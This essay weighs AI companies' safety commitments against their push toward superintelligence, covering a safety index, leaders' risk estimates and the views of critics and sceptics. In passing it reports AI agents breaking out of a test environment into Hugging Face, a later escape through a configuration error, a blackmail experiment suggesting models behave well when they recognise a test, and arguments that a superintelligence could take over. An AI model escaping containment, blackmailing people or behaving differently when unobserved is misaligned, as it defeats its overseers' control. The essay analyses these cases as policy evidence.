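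The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, also campaigns on AI policy. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and it promotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. One indicator in the information-sharing domain is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so companies can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's policy. Axios pointed out that several graders share the institute's concerns. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. The institute openly intends the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

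These views probably affect the level of the grades more than their order. A grader who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence will mark every company down, but can still see that one monitors its agents and another doesn't. The order has a different weakness, which is that it rewards disclosure. Four of the nine companies did not answer the questionnaire, and the institute can't verify what the others told it. The text of the index also mistakenly gives C- as the highest grade for existential safety, while its table shows D+.

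The 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the pauses that followed. It found that four companies had weakened their promises to stop. Google DeepMind's first framework said the company "would" put development on hold if its safeguards were not ready. The second said this "may" be part of the response, and the third and later versions omitted the promise. In April 2026 Meta replaced "Stop", its rule for models at the Critical level, with "Develop with mitigations". OpenAI dropped an earlier rule against releasing models above a medium level of risk, but kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level. When it paused work on Astra in August, it went further than that promise required.

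### Large benefits as a reason for caution

Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases has an extra reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also prevent the cures. Amodei describes his career in these terms. He trained as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine, and was working on its risks by 2016. On this view, forecasting great benefits is consistent with warning of disaster, and the safety programme is meant to protect the benefits by preventing the disaster.

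Several leaders have said how likely they think a disaster is:

- Musk estimated in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad".
- Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".
- Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the risk was not zero and that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be.
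- Altman described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us", without attaching a probability to it.

These statements are hard to compare because the speakers did not define the disaster in the same way or give a timeframe for it. They are also a poor guide to how a company behaves. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, yet the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The chief executive of Z.ai signed the call to ban superintelligence, but his company got an F for existential safety.

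Russell condemns the companies over such numbers. In Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), he complains that companies admit to a risk of "one in ten, one in five, even one in three", although he names no leader. He wants proof that the risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million per year, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, a million times his limit.

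Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed. It depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, and he says the right choices can make it very small. His 25 per cent estimate is best understood as a guess about whether people will make those choices. That reading makes his statements consistent, but it also means he thought there was a substantial chance that companies and governments would choose badly.

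Amodei calls his argument for taking part anyway the "Race to the Top". He believes Anthropic can lower the total risk from AI, compared with a world without the company, by making other developers more careful. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Competition for staff also puts pressure on rivals. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He says "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

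Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". The index goes further and calls Anthropic arguably "the leading driver of the superintelligence race". This acceleration is the best objection to the "race to the top" argument, especially since Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two by slowing down. If competition from Anthropic has already brought dangerous models forward by a year, it has offset much of that gain.

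The argument depends on what would happen if one careful company abstained, which nobody can observe. Rivals' behaviour gives some indirect evidence. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, as Amodei's theory predicts. The pause promises fit the theory less well. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had dropped its promise to halt by the end of that year. Anthropic still had its own pause commitment then, so its example did not stop the other two companies from changing theirs.

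A reviewer for the index claimed the opposite, that Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't support that very well either, because only Meta, among the other three companies, changed its rules afterwards. Anthropic seems to have less influence on other companies' written commitments, whether to strengthen or weaken them, than its chief executive and its critics suppose. Amodei's position would become hard to defend if rivals kept matching Anthropic's products while ignoring its safeguards. About five years after Anthropic was founded, six of the nine companies in the index still had failing grades for existential safety.

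### The argument that the companies should stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a company that expects superintelligence within a few years can't have a safety plan that works, and its forecast is a reason to stop building it.

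Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, but gives nobody a way to choose the system's goals.
2. The goals that emerge may match the developers' wishes only under the conditions of training. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.
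3. A superintelligence with strange goals would use the world's resources to pursue them. People would die because they were in the way, even if the system did not hate them.
4. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The first full test comes with a system that can, and nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

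Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends mostly on how difficult alignment is. They are far more confident about the outcome than about the date, and if alignment needs many decades of research, superintelligence in 2040 would also come too early. They agree with Anthropic that one company achieves little by stopping alone, but they call for a worldwide ban with international monitoring of advanced chips, while Anthropic aims to stay at the front.

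The best reply is to dispute the fourth step. If ability rises smoothly, as Shah and colleagues assume, the first system able to take over will differ only a little from the last one that couldn't, and much of what researchers learned from the earlier system should still apply. But a small increase in ability can greatly expand what a system has the opportunity to do. Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggested that a model may behave well partly because it recognises a test, and a system able to take over might recognise that it no longer had to pass one.

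To produce evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers would have to find faults that arose by accident in a capable model, correct them, and show that they did not return in several more capable successors. So far Anthropic has shown more success at finding faults than at correcting them permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares could also dismiss a long record of repairs because none of the repaired models would be superintelligent. That makes their claim very hard to disprove before it is too late to matter. A company that claims its methods will work on superintelligence can't test that claim in advance either.

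Other critics who see a conflict do not think disaster is certain. Krueger, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", but welcomed their recent gestures towards a coordinated slowdown. Russell demands a very low level of risk, which a developer could in principle achieve. These critics consider the current plans inadequate but think more time could help. Tegmark, who objects to the entente strategy, and the AI Futures Project, which calls for a pause, take a similar view.

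### Doubts about both the promise and the danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think both kinds of forecast exaggerate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and the much slower process of people adopting those products and reorganising their work around them.

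Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories around electric power. Hospitals have also had disappointing results with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect people to be especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous.

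On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, Amodei and Yudkowsky both wrongly assume that a very capable system will quickly have great power over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient through audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security than prepare for a superintelligence.

Their premise is about timelines, especially how quickly people adopt AI. Amodei accepts many of the same obstacles but expects powerful AI to overcome them much faster. The comparison with electricity will look wrong if regulators approve an unusual number of highly effective drugs in the early 2030s, or if hospitals hand over important decisions to AI within a few years. But if AI systems pass every test and medicine still improves at its old pace, Amodei's forecast will look wrong.

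However, slow adoption does little to prevent accidents inside the companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly, as Anthropic's growing use of Claude in its research shows. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have prevented the break-in. Alberto leaves open whether the hacks of 2026 came from an uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". The second escape at OpenAI, through a configuration error, fits either explanation. Repeated escapes from systems that outside experts had judged secure would be much harder to blame on negligence.

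Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are more hostile to the industry. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat the promise of abundance and the threat of extinction as two versions of the same sales pitch, because both make the product sound immensely powerful. They argue that both also distract people from existing harms, such as poor working conditions and unfair automated decisions. Mensch, whose company sells AI, takes a similar view. He calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and worries more about AI's influence on how people think and vote.

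Some of the index's graders also think the companies focus on the wrong dangers. One complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" that was disconnected from real risks, including death. The findings for the same domain include a warning about "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences in the largest risks are marginal. A safety programme can therefore serve as marketing even when the dangers it describes are real.

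Bender and Hanna's explanation relies heavily on motive, and a motive can't show that a claim is false. A company may profit from saying that its model can break into computers even if the claim is true. Linux's maintainers can check the flaws OpenAI sent them. Russell and Krueger, university professors with no chatbot to promote, are more worried than the companies. Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest and adds that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he could influence it.

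Independent confirmation of dangerous abilities counts against the claim that companies invent them. So do warnings that cost a company sales, as with the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But this evidence does not rebut the complaint about neglected harms. Families have filed a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves, and a company can prepare carefully for superintelligence while handling those cases badly.

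### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accepts that AI is promising but rejects the alarm about it. In October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted he was afraid of the technology. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

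Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to write rules that suit the company better than the public. Large companies can gain even from rules that cost them money. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer 20 million dollars a year. A company with 10 billion dollars in revenue loses 0.2 per cent of it, while a start-up with 50 million loses 40 per cent and may have to close.

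A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be necessary, so to support the charge Sacks has to show that the danger is small as well as that Anthropic has a motive. He argued in August 2025 that the predictions of doom had been wrong. In his account, they assumed that one model would improve itself and race ahead of the others, while the leading models had in fact stayed close together. His point about closeness has held up fairly well, since the leading American companies are still only months apart, but his doubt about self-improvement looks weaker after METR found that AI accounts for much of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress.

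Amodei answered Sacks within days. He pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption spares the start-up in the example, but not a rival that is large enough to fall under the law and still much smaller than Anthropic. It therefore answers the complaint about start-ups better than the wider charge.

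The lobbying record in the index does not fit well with the charge that large AI companies as a group want safety laws to shut out competitors. If they did, they should have supported such laws together. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, while Amodei gave it cautious support after raising objections. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an Illinois safety bill that a trade association representing Google and Meta opposed.

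Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Brockman, have also backed groups on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a group that supports regulation. Brockman co-founded a political group that has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group.

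Altman's record fits the charge at some times but not others. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for a federal licensing system, which established companies might well cope with more easily than new ones. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By November 2026 he was again proposing limits. Either capture or real concern about the risks could explain his 2023 and 2026 positions, but his 2025 position is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out rivals through safety rules.

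Mensch has made much the same accusation as Sacks, that large companies use exaggerated fears to get rules that lock out smaller ones. He doesn't share the optimism about AGI, so people can accept the charge of regulatory capture whatever they expect from the technology. The charge would be much weaker if Anthropic campaigned for a law that cost it more than its competitors, and stronger if the company opposed bills based on Amodei's own five principles, as Bullock predicts.

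### The same action under four explanations

Supporters of each position can explain most of what the companies have done:

| What the company did | Safety and ambition are consistent | The company should stop | Promise and danger are inflated | The safety programme is excessive or self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | It has to stay at the front to influence its rivals | Voluntary safety fails under competition | The danger was never as close as the company claimed | The rule was unnecessary and had become expensive |
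| OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped | It learned from an incident and improved its controls | It restarted after a warning that should have ended the work | It had an ordinary security problem | It lost time to less cautious competitors |
| Amodei proposed a legal wait before new models help build their successors | He wants to raise the standard for everyone | A wait of two or three months is far too short | He advertised a product so powerful that it needs its own law | He wants to slow the companies that are catching up |

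Further announcements of this kind will change few minds. A company's actions are more informative when the four positions lead to different predictions about them. For instance, embedded evaluators might conclude that a model is too dangerous to use just as a rival is about to release a similar one. A company trying to lead a race to the top would be expected to hold its model back and publish the finding, while one that uses safety mainly for publicity would be expected to dispute the finding or restrict the evaluators' access.
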